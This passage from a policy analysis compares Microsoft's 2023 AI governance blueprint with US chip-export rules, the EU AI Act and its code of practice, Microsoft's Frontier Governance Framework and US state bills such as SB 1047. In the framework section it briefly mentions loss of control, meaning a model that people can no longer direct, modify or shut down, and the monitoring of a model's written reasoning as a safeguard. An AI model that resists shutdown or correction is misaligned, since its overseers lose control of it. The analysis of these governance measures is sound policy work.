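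A large cloud company could get a general authorisation from the government instead of applying for each chip shipment. In return, it had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff vetting, and keep records of where its chips were. These conditions resemble those of the data-centre licence Microsoft proposed.

The general authorisation also limited where an American company could put its AI computing power. The company had to keep at least half in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7% in any single country in the middle group. For example, a company with a million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have sent no more than 70,000 to India.

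Under the rule, companies would also need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions mainly for allied countries. Microsoft had warned in 2023 that moving a model across a border was trivial, and this was the first US rule aimed directly at that problem. It exempted open-weight models because people abroad could already download them.

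Microsoft accepted the security conditions. When the rule came out, Smith said he was confident the company could fully meet them. On 27 February, in a post on Microsoft's policy blog, he asked the Trump administration to keep them but remove the quantity limits for countries in the middle group. He argued that customers in places such as Poland and India would doubt whether they could rely on American suppliers and might turn to Chinese ones. He took the same position in Senate testimony in May.

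This was consistent with the blueprint, which proposed security standards for data centres but no limit on how many a company could run or where. It also suited Microsoft's business. The company was spending about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, more than half of it in the United States, so it could easily meet the requirement to keep half its computing power there. The limits on the middle group could have cost it sales, but the security conditions would have burdened smaller competitors more if they did not already work to US government standards.

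On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it and told its staff not to enforce it. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with the countries in the middle group. The department dropped the security conditions, which Microsoft had suggested keeping, along with the quantity limits. Older licence requirements for chip exports to China and many other countries, including much of the Middle East, remained.

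## Microsoft and the EU AI Act, 2023 to 2026

Smith presented the European edition of the blueprint in Brussels on 29 June 2023. Unlike the United States, the EU already had a draft law on AI. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament had adopted its own version two weeks before Smith spoke. The two institutions were then negotiating the final text with the member states.

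### The European edition of the blueprint

Smith (2023), in *Advancing AI governance in Europe and internationally*, supported most of the draft AI Act. He wrote that Microsoft "fully" supported requiring developers of high-risk AI to manage risks, test their systems and keep monitoring them after sale. He gave the same support to rules that would let people know when they were dealing with an AI system or looking at AI-generated content. He also approved of the planned EU database of high-risk systems, which resembled the public registry Microsoft wanted in the United States. Foo (2023), in *Microsoft president goes to Europe to shape AI regulation debate*, reported Smith's view that the blueprint's five points aligned with the EU's proposal.

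Smith asked for few changes. Parliament's version put duties on the developers of all foundation models, but he wanted them to apply only to "a defined class of highly capable foundation models" and to reflect each model's risk. He also noted that the draft did not expressly require "know your customer" checks, which he considered key to meeting the Act's obligations. He did not ask for an amendment, but said Microsoft would help its customers apply the checks voluntarily.

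Smith suggested that European authorities buying high-risk AI could require suppliers to prove through third-party audits that they met international standards. This went further than Microsoft's proposal for the United States, under which suppliers would have vouched for their own compliance with the NIST framework.

Smith proposed licences for highly capable models as part of a voluntary G7 code, which the signatory countries would agree to incorporate into their national systems. He did not directly ask the EU to put model licences into the Act, though he wrote that powerful models needed "new regulations" and that operators of AI infrastructure needed obligations, and he mentioned licensed data centres when he described the safety brakes. The G7 published a code of conduct that October that did not include licences. The EU was the one place where legislators could have added a licence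 to a major AI bill within months, and Microsoft chose a slower and less certain route there.

### The Act's rules for general-purpose models

Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for roughly what Microsoft called a foundation model, and calls the company that puts one on the market its "provider".

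Every provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, give businesses that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers that release open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below this threshold or change the threshold. The provider does not need permission to release such a model, but it has additional duties. It must evaluate the model (including by attacking it to find its faults), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attackers.

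| Subject | Microsoft's blueprint | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | A few highly capable models, with no threshold set | All general-purpose models, with further duties above a presumed 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Notice of training | In advance | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of knowing that the model will cross it |
| Release | Licence | No permission needed |
| Testing | By internal and external experts | By internal or external testers |
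| After release | Monitor the model and report problems | Keep managing risks and report serious incidents |
| Data centres | Licence for the operator | The model's provider must secure the infrastructure |
| Cloud customers | Identity checks and reports of large training runs | No such duty |
| AI-made content | The deployer labels it | The provider marks it, and the deployer discloses deepfakes |
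| Penalties | Not specified | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
| Models already on sale | Not decided | Two extra years to comply |

The two schemes have similar notice requirements. A developer can usually predict a model's training compute, so the two-week period for giving notice will often begin before training does.

The Act and Microsoft's proposal differ most on release. Under the Act, the provider of a very capable model tests it, decides that the remaining risk is acceptable and puts it on sale. The Commission can later order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. Under Microsoft's proposed licence, the regulator would have made its decision before the model was released.

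Unlike the blueprint, however, the Act has penalties. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Microsoft, whose revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, 3% would be roughly $8.5 billion.

The schemes also make different companies responsible for the data centre. If an OpenAI model runs in a Microsoft data centre, the Act makes OpenAI responsible for the infrastructure's security, and OpenAI would have to get Microsoft's cooperation by contract. The blueprint would have made Microsoft directly answerable to the regulator, so on this point the EU asked less of Microsoft as a cloud operator than Microsoft had proposed in 2023.

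### Microsoft's objections to the code of practice

The Act sets out model providers' duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains in detail how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies and others. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes it as voluntary but also as the default way for a provider to show that it complies. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security applies to providers of models with systemic risk.

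Microsoft's requests for changes are public in Germany, where companies must file the papers they send to the government. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), Microsoft's entry in the German lobby register, lists nine papers on the AI Act from December 2024 to March 2026. Two of them detail what the company wanted from the code.

Microsoft called for "substantial revisions" in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which the German economy ministry received on 10 February 2025. It opposed requiring companies to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on certain safety work, arguing that this might discourage them from automating the work. It wanted companies to update the authorities only after a major change in a model's risk, instead of reporting every six months on whether they were following their own safety rules. It also objected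 to giving outside evaluators engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access to models.

Microsoft welcomed several improvements in the third draft, but on 8 April it sent the ministry *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* with further objections. The most important concerned outside testing. The draft would have required external assessment of models with systemic risk. Microsoft wanted the code only to encourage it, and before release only if three conditions were met:

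- the model posed additional risks compared with existing ones
- the provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks itself
- the provider could find qualified assessors

A company with a strong safety team would never meet the middle condition, so the code would not even have encouraged Microsoft or OpenAI to bring in outsiders before release. Yet outside testing is useful for such a company too, because its own experts may share its assumptions or its interest in a quick launch. Microsoft argued that the Act itself allows either internal or external testing, that few outsiders could assess these risks, and that there were no agreed standards for judging their work.

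The draft would also have required a provider, four weeks after notifying the authorities of a model, to send them its forecasts of the model's abilities and its plans for assessing and reducing the risks. Microsoft wanted to remove this duty because training would usually still be under way, so it argued that the information would be incomplete and misleading. It preferred that each company rely on its own safety framework during development and report on the model when it went on sale. Microsoft's argument has some force for forecasts, which may be wrong, but less for plans, because a regulator reads a plan to see what the company will do if the forecast is wrong.

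Microsoft asked for reporting to be limited to confirmed serious incidents, excluding "near-misses", whose scope it found unclear. Aviation, which Microsoft often cited as a model for AI safety, collects reports of near misses because they reveal faults before anyone is hurt. A clearer definition of the term would have met Microsoft's objection while keeping those reports.

Several other requests concerned the boundary between a model and the applications built on it. Microsoft wanted the code to cover only risks that a developer can assess in the model itself. It wanted "harmful manipulation" to be an optional subject, because an application's design and use strongly affect whether it manipulates anyone. It also opposed requiring developers to monitor how deployed systems were used. In the February paper, Microsoft had said it would be enough to investigate reports from the companies using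 the model and act on them as appropriate.

The experts did not accept all of this. The final code of 10 July 2025 kept harmful manipulation among the risks providers must assess. It also kept independent external evaluation, except for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for providers that searched for qualified evaluators without success.

Microsoft still signed the code of practice, as MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* confirms. It had declined to comment when the code came out, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Code of practice presenting AI Act enforcement details unveiled*, but on 18 July Smith told Reuters that the company would probably sign. The web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* dates the commitments of Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic to 30 July and adds that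 Meta refused. On 11 July, OpenAI had already announced that it intended to sign, so it is safest to treat 30 July as the latest date for Microsoft's commitment. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply three days later.

### Meetings, money and other people's positions

*The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, gives figures from the EU Transparency Register as of 11 May 2026. Microsoft declared €7 million a year for lobbying the EU institutions, 40% more than in 2020. Meta declared at least €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. In Germany, where a separate register covers lobbying of the federal parliament and government, Microsoft reported about €1.7 million for the year to June 2025.

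9to5Mac reported that Microsoft had 36 meetings with senior Commission staff from January to June 2025, second only to Amazon, and 34 with members of the European Parliament. That is more than one meeting every two working days, and the true number is probably higher because the EU's disclosure rules cover only meetings with senior figures.

Microsoft also lobbies on cloud computing, competition, privacy and energy, so neither the spending nor the meetings can be attributed to the AI Act alone. But MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports the same two groups' finding that technology companies lobbied more on AI than on any other subject in the first half of 2025. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) reports their estimate that lobbying spending by the whole digital industry rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151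 million in 2025.

Both groups campaign for stricter limits on corporate lobbying. LobbyControl warns that companies declare the sums themselves and that the register contains many errors. The figures allow rough comparisons between companies, but they do not show what any company asked for or obtained.

Trade associations made some requests that do not appear in Microsoft's two papers on the code. In June 2025 the German association Bitkom wanted a grace period for carrying out the code, and its *AI Act Simplification* (2025) proposed that, in the long term, systemic risk be judged by a model's capabilities. BSA (2026), a software industry association, likewise recommended basing the rules for general-purpose models more on capability, as Microsoft had in 2023. Euronews (2025) reported that the lobby group CCIA wanted to raise the compute threshold. The report named Amazon, Apple, Google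 and Uber, but not Microsoft, among CCIA's members.

Microsoft Deutschland belongs to Bitkom and says in its German register entry that it helps write its associations' position papers. It therefore shares some responsibility for them. But an association's paper is a compromise among its members, so it does not prove that Microsoft wanted any particular clause.

In June 2023 Time published documents showing that OpenAI, which lobbied separately, had told EU officials in September 2022 that GPT-3, a predecessor of GPT-4, was not in itself a high-risk system. Time also reported that Microsoft and Google had argued for placing the strictest duties on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, rather than on those that made general-purpose systems. The blueprint therefore partly changed Microsoft's position. The company still wanted the rules for applications to fall on whoever used the AI, but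 it now accepted special duties for developers of the most capable models.

### The delay of 2026

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a delay to parts of the AI Act. Euronews reported that the Commission proposed the delay because member states had been slow to put the Act into practice and companies needed time to adapt. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch warned that people could meanwhile be refused loans by biased AI without knowing it.

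Trade associations pressed for the delay. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) asked the EU to quickly pass a separate law postponing the high-risk rules and to settle the other changes later. In March the German internet association eco, to which Microsoft Deutschland also belongs, went further in its *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026), which calls the extensions positive but insufficient.

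On 30 January, Microsoft (2026) welcomed the Digital Omnibus as a "constructive step" when discussing the package's data protection and online privacy measures. The paper does not mention the AI Act's deadlines, so it is not evidence that the company wanted them postponed.

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the Digital Omnibus closely matched the demands of big technology companies and associations such as CCIA. They found that 114 companies and only nine civil society organisations had attended the Commission's five "reality check" workshops. The attendance figures are good evidence of unequal access, but the match between demands and results does not show which company caused which change.

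The Council approved the AI part of the package on 29 June 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), and the amending regulation followed on 8 July. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |
| The Commission's power to fine their providers | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models sold before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 |
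| High-risk uses, such as critical infrastructure and hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay is 16 months for high-risk uses and a year for regulated products. It does not affect the most capable models as such. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which uses Microsoft's experience to explain the changes to businesses, notes that the main obligations on general-purpose models are generally unchanged.

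Microsoft also tried to influence how Germany would enforce the Act. In a February 2026 paper on the German implementing law, Microsoft (2026) raised concerns that powers authorities could exercise remotely through a provider's programming interface could harm data security, the running of cloud services and providers' procedural rights. The paper shows that Microsoft wanted limits on such powers once they were in prospect. This does not contradict the blueprint, which had not said what powers an AI regulator should have.

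### How the lobbying fits the blueprint

Much of what Microsoft asked for follows from the blueprint. In the German register, Microsoft lists as an aim a sensible division of responsibility "along the AI technology stack" between developers of foundation models, providers of AI systems and their users. Its attempt to keep harmful manipulation and the monitoring of applications out of the code rests on the same idea. Its opposition to detailed paperwork for every general-purpose model also follows from the blueprint, since in 2023 it had wanted special rules for only a few.

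Microsoft's position on outside testing is much harder to reconcile with the blueprint, which had made testing a condition of the licence. In 2025 Microsoft wanted it to be optional. Its legal defence is reasonable as far as it goes, because the code was supposed to explain the Act and the Act lets companies choose. But Microsoft also cited a shortage of evaluators and standards, which was at least as serious in May 2023, when it proposed the condition.

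The blueprint also called for giving the regulator advance notice of training runs, and in July 2023 Microsoft promised to write a safety plan before training any highly capable model. In 2025 it opposed a rule that would have required it to send such a plan to the authorities during training. These positions are consistent only if the plan was for Microsoft's own use, which would defeat the blueprint's aim of informing the regulator early enough to act.

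Microsoft also asked for weaker duties after a model's release than it had proposed in the blueprint. The blueprint called for continuing checks, but in February 2025 Microsoft suggested that developers wait for customers to report problems. The division into layers does not fully justify this change, because the developer of a model is often the only company that can see the same misuse occurring across many customers' applications. Microsoft was right, however, that monitoring all those applications would raise privacy problems.

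The aims Microsoft lists for the AI Act in the German register do not include licensing, only "sensible requirements" for providers of foundation models. Together with the G7 proposal of 2023, this suggests that Microsoft never made a licence a priority in Europe. Microsoft's decision to sign the code counts in its favour, because it accepted outside evaluation that it had tried to make optional, and Meta's refusal showed that a large company could decline to sign.

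The delay fits Microsoft's view that existing law could deal with most applications, but it conflicts with the company's position on critical infrastructure. Speaking in Brussels in June 2023, Smith wanted work on safety brakes to begin before the AI Act came into force. The Act's nearest equivalent, the requirement that high-risk AI systems include a way to stop them, will now apply to infrastructure only from December 2027, four and a half years later.

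## The voluntary framework of 2025 compared with the 2023 licence

In February 2025 Microsoft published the Frontier Governance Framework, its own rules for assessing and releasing its most capable models. The framework covers many of the same subjects as the licence Microsoft proposed in 2023, including tests before release and protection against theft, but it gives regulators no part in the decision.

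### The promise made in Seoul

The framework grew out of the AI Seoul Summit, which South Korea and the UK hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024. Microsoft and 15 other developers agreed there to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. According to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), the thresholds were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Microsoft published the first version of its framework in February 2025, the month of that summit.

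The commitments were voluntary, and some people doubted they would be enough. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but told Tech Monitor that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany them. Four major developers had already agreed at the Bletchley summit of November 2023 to open their models to testing before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had still not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

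### Which models and capabilities the framework covers

The latest version is Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in February 2026. In it, Microsoft tracks five capabilities that could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. Three were there from the start:

- helping someone develop and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- helping someone carry out highly disruptive cyberattacks
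- advanced autonomy, meaning the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research

The 2026 version added two risks: loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Microsoft has not set thresholds for either and is still researching how to test for them. The framework therefore covers a model's ability to resist being shut down, the danger the blueprint's safety brakes were meant to address, but does not define the level at which it would delay a release.

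The framework covers Microsoft's own models. If Microsoft only sells a model made by OpenAI or another developer, the model comes under the company's general AI governance programme instead. The framework would therefore not have covered GPT-4, the blueprint's example of a highly capable model. It does cover another developer's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it (trains it further) with more than a third of the compute used for the original. Where Microsoft does not know the original figure, it assumes 10²⁵ FLOP, which puts the threshold at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

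Microsoft has also changed the criteria for which of its own models need screening. The first version of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) required screening for any model that its teams were optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and for any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Since 2026, the framework has required screening for any model that falls under the frontier rules of applicable laws, such as those of the EU, California and New York.

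The new test probably covers more models. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the smaller of the two imaginary models described earlier, at 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would now need screening on compute alone. But Microsoft dropped the clause about models it expected to be unusually capable, so an efficient model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP could go unscreened unless the European Commission designated it. The framework's reach now also depends on legislators. If they raised a threshold or repealed a law, fewer models would need screening even if Microsoft left its text unchanged.

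### From the first screening to a risk level

The first screening uses general benchmarks, not tests of dangerous abilities. Microsoft measures six skills: general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, software engineering, and the ability to plan, use tools and act alone. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since easier tests would not reveal further progress. It screens each model during and after pre-training, after the later stages of training and before release, then at least every six months.

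A model that shows "frontier capabilities" moves on to a deeper assessment. The 2025 version defined these as performance significantly better than the existing best in one skill, or better than the existing best in most skills. A model that only matched a dangerous competitor would not have qualified, which was a serious weakness. The 2026 version removes the definition without replacing it. Microsoft can now include such a model, but outsiders have no way to tell whether Microsoft should.

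In the deeper assessment, testers look for the tracked capabilities directly. They try to bring out everything the model can do, for example by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or running several copies together, because a model that fails a simple test may succeed with better tools. They use resources similar to those a real attacker might have.

Microsoft may also consider circumstances outside the model, including how much the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools and open-weight models. This makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if everyone has an equally good one. But as open-weight models improve, the same ability adds less, so Microsoft might give it a lower rating even though the total danger has grown.

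Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each capability. Low and medium models can go ahead under its ordinary rules. The upper two levels require further review and safeguards:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Meaningfully helps an expert create a new threat, or a person with some scientific training create a known one | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |
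| Cyber operations | Meaningfully helps an attacker of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | Helps a low-skilled attacker exploit major flaws, or helps well-resourced experts defeat hardened targets |
| Advanced autonomy | Completes general tasks worth several days of human work, or nearly all coding tasks at expert level | Automates all of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour |

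Microsoft chose descriptions over numerical limits because methods of assessing these risks are still immature. The descriptions are a reasonable first attempt at capability thresholds, but applying them requires a lot of judgement, and two experts could disagree about whether a model's help was "meaningful".

### Safeguards, sign-off and the pause

If a model is rated high, Microsoft tightens security by limiting access to the model's weights, encrypting them and using several layers of protection. Together, these measures should stop most criminal groups and disloyal employees. For a critical model, Microsoft expects to need measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, and it acknowledges that security practices for this level still need work.

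Microsoft also tries to make the model safer to use, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, watching for abuse, or releasing it first to a small group of trusted users. It then tests the model again, and the risk rating must fall to low or medium before release.

Staff next send a recommendation to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, or to their delegates. Staff must argue that the safeguards have lowered the risk enough, that the model's additional benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can release it securely. The executives make the final decision and are responsible for checking that staff prepared the recommendation in good faith.

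If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause development and deployment until better safeguards exist. Microsoft itself decides when a risk is too great and when the pause can end.

### The two schemes side by side

| | 2023 licence, as proposed | Framework, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threshold set by the regulator, based first on compute and later on capability | The model falls under frontier laws, or Microsoft has fine-tuned it heavily |
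| Notice of training runs | To the regulator, in advance | None |
| Outside testing | Required before release | In a form that Microsoft's internal experts choose |
| Who decides on release | The regulator, by implication | Microsoft's executives or their delegates |
| Monitoring | Continuing checks after release | Checks for abuse, and a new screening at least every six months |
| Data-centre security | A separate licence for the operator | Microsoft's own measures, which increase with the risk rating |
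| Information to government | A regular exchange with the regulator | What the law requires, and what Microsoft considers appropriate |
| Penalty for breach | Not specified | None in the framework |

The blueprint states no penalties, but it implies one, because Microsoft supported Altman's call for an agency that could "take that license away", as Cheddar reported. Losing the licence would be a severe penalty for a company whose product depends on it.

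The requirement for outside testing is also weaker under the framework than under the licence. An outside expert may test the model through an API, or may only review tests that Microsoft ran. Internal experts choose between these options. They are independent of the team that built the model, which is a useful protection, but they still work for Microsoft. The government may get some access separately. AllMind's *Trump admin. moves further into AI oversight* reports an agreement under which the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could evaluate Microsoft's models before public release.

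The most important difference is that Microsoft judges its own compliance and can change the rules. The framework is subject to internal audit and oversight by the board, and employees can report concerns anonymously. These arrangements may catch a careless team, but they would do less if senior executives wanted to interpret a rule generously.

Microsoft used its freedom to amend the rules within a year. It made them stricter by adding the two new capabilities and another round of screening, and by promising to publish every material revision within 30 days. Other changes loosened them. In 2025 Microsoft promised to repeat the deeper assessment at least every six months, but now it will do so only after a material change to the released model's risk, such as significant fine-tuning. It also reviews the framework every 12 months instead of every six, and no longer gives automated monitoring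 of a model's written reasoning as an example of its safeguards.

The looser schedule for deeper assessments could miss new risks, because attackers can find new ways to use a model that has not changed, and the six-monthly screening, which uses general benchmarks, might not reveal them. On the other hand, repeating an expensive test on an unchanged model may reveal little. Microsoft wrote in its change log that it wanted to match emerging industry practice. Under a licence, it would have had to persuade the regulator before loosening the schedule.

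### One model under both schemes

Suppose Microsoft trains the larger imaginary model, at 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Partway through training, the model begins to find unknown flaws in common software and combine them into working attacks. An amateur could use it to shut down a hospital's computers, so it should be rated high for cyber operations.

Under the licence, the regulator would have known about the training run before it started. Experts would probably have found the ability at one of the checkpoints. While training continued, the regulator could then have begun preparing its decision or warned the companies that make the software.

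Under the framework, Microsoft's screening should detect the improvement in software engineering and lead to the deeper assessment. After rating the model high, Microsoft would tighten security around the weights. It would not have to tell the government at this stage unless a law required it.

Both schemes might then lead to the same sensible result, an early release only to security firms. The framework lists release to trusted users among its safeguards, and the licence could have limited access similarly.

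The schemes could lead to different outcomes if Microsoft wanted a general release. Suppose it trains the model to refuse requests for attacks, and the new version refuses 99 times out of 100. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. With good monitoring, Microsoft might close the attacker's account long before the hundredth attempt, but a patient attacker could open several accounts.

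The framework does not specify whether such a model now counts as medium. The executives could decide that it does, and that its value to honest programmers outweighs the remaining risk, while a regulator could refuse approval after seeing the same results. The executives have an incentive to approve a release because their company would earn the revenue, while hospitals would bear much of the damage from an attack. A regulator may have more reason to refuse, because the public would blame it for an attack but might never notice the benefits of a model it had kept off the market.

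The result under the framework could also change if a competitor had already released a similar open-weight model, because Microsoft could then argue that its own model added little to what was available. The blueprint did not say whether a regulator should accept that argument.

The licence would not always be safer than the framework. If the regulator took six months to decide on a model, and a foreign developer released an equally capable one in the meantime, American security firms might have to wait for capabilities that attackers already had. The framework could also be stricter if no safeguard worked, because Microsoft's own rule would then require it to stop development, while the blueprint did not specify whether the regulator could order that.

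If OpenAI had trained the model and Microsoft had only sold it, the licence would still have applied in full. Without the licence, the decision on the model's risks would depend on OpenAI's own rules and Microsoft's general product review.

### What Microsoft asked of Washington in 2025

The framework appeared as the new Trump administration was asking for advice on AI. On 6 February 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy requested comments on an AI Action Plan. NITRD's page of the comments received describes the plan's purpose as sustaining and enhancing America's "AI dominance". Comments closed in mid-March, and Fortune (2025) found that the biggest companies "don't all want the same things".

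Microsoft asked for investment in AI infrastructure, training in AI skills and access to data, according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). This summary doesn't mention a licence, but it is too brief to show that Microsoft's submission didn't mention one either. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, asked the government to support research on testing frontier models. Six companies made this request jointly, so it is only weak evidence of Microsoft's own priorities.

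In *Winning the AI Race*, his prepared testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May, Smith (2025) argued that the United States had to develop AI, spread its use at home and export it to allies. He asked for faster permits for power lines and data centres, more federal money for research, and wider access to government data. He estimated that the country would need to recruit and train half a million new electricians over the next decade.

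In his testimony, Smith did not call for a licence for AI models, a new regulator or safety brakes, nor did he say that Microsoft had changed its position on them. He did support security standards for data centres through export rules, which preserved part of the 2023 idea for sites abroad.

In 2023 Microsoft used the layers of the technology stack to decide which company should carry which legal duty. In 2025 Smith used them to explain where businesses needed support, and wrote that the country had to help the private sector "at every layer".

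In written answers after the hearing, Smith described a smaller role for government than he had in 2023. He praised "industry-led voluntary standards" as a source of American competitiveness, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He wanted NIST to develop ways of checking whether AI tests are scientifically valid, and to assemble sets of tests for particular risks. He also supported the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. None of this would require a developer to submit a model for approval. Smith was still open to some new regulation, and told Senator Maria Cantwell that Microsoft would work with her on a comprehensive federal privacy law.

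Altman's change was more explicit. In 2023 he had asked for a licensing agency. At the 2025 hearing he called rules on releasing AI "disastrous", though accounts differ on which rules he meant. Lima-Strong (2025), summarising the hearing for Tech Policy Press, refers to proposals that developers vet their systems before release. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, says that Altman was rejecting government approval before release. Altman directly reversed his 2023 position if Wildeford is right, but rejected something even milder than a licence if Lima-Strong's wording is closer.

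Smith and Altman also differed when Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST standards. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025) records that Smith said yes, while Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." By September 2026, Altman was more favourable to official checks, at least voluntary ones. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), he called the Trump administration's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process".

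Smith's omission shows that Microsoft would no longer raise licensing before an unsympathetic committee, but not that the company had abandoned the idea. The hearing was about competition with China, and its chairman, Senator Ted Cruz, opened by saying that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported "paternalism" towards AI. Smith wanted faster permits and looser export limits, so he had good reason to avoid the subject of licensing. In September 2023, by contrast, he had testified to senators who were writing their own licensing proposal.

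### Groundwork for regulation, or a substitute?

One can read the framework as groundwork for later law. A regulator could adopt its risk levels as the capability thresholds Microsoft had wanted in 2023, and replace the executives' decision with its own. Microsoft also wrote that better assessment methods would be necessary "if countries are to meaningfully calibrate risk thresholds", so it evidently expected governments to set such thresholds.

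The other reading is that Microsoft offered the framework in place of regulation. In 2023 the company had argued against relying on developers' self-restraint, yet the framework relies on Microsoft's own self-restraint. Its lobbying on the EU code gives this reading some support, because two months after publishing the framework it wanted such documents to replace early reports to the authorities. Smith's written answers to the Senate also give it some support, because he recommended voluntary standards without describing them as a step towards binding ones.

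The second reading better fits Microsoft's conduct in 2025. The company published its own rules, promoted voluntary standards in Washington and tried to reduce outside involvement in Brussels. But Microsoft and 15 competitors had each promised in Seoul to publish a framework, so there is no need to assume that Microsoft designed its framework to prevent legislation.

The position had changed by February 2026, largely because of legislators. Microsoft's change log attributes the revision of its framework to the EU code and new laws in California and New York. One addition was harmful manipulation, which Microsoft had tried and failed to make optional in the EU code. California went further by making large frontier developers liable to civil penalties if they break their own published frameworks. Where that law applies, Microsoft still writes the rules and decides on release, but others can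 also determine whether it has followed them.

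## State AI laws and federal pre-emption, 2024 to 2026

With no federal law on frontier models, several US states wrote their own. Microsoft supported a California bill on labelling AI-made content in 2024. In June 2025 it called for federal pre-emption of state rules on frontier model safety, meaning that federal law would displace them. Its position on most of the bills is less clear. The table also gives the position of BSA, a trade association that includes Microsoft.

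| Bill | Core duty | Microsoft | BSA | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Test the largest models and guard against catastrophic harm | Preferred a national law | Opposed unless amended | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California AB 3211 | Label AI-made images, video and audio | Supported | Critical of it earlier in the year | Lapsed in August 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Unclear | Unclear | In force since January 2026 |
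| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reports | Unclear | Unclear | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Unclear | Unclear | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### SB 1047, the bill closest to the blueprint

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. By June the bill contained much of what Microsoft had proposed a year earlier. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

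The bill would have covered the larger of the two imaginary models described earlier, because its training would cost about $137 million at $2 per chip-hour. If the price fell to $1.40, the same training would cost about $95 million and the bill would no longer cover the model, although it would be just as capable. The committee saw this problem, and its amendments let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, change the compute threshold from 2027, but only legislators could change the $100 million cost threshold.

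Before training, a developer would have to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and send the division a written safety plan. Before release, it would have to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It would then have to add reasonable safeguards. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

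| | Microsoft's blueprint | SB 1047, June 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notify the regulator | Send the regulator a safety plan |
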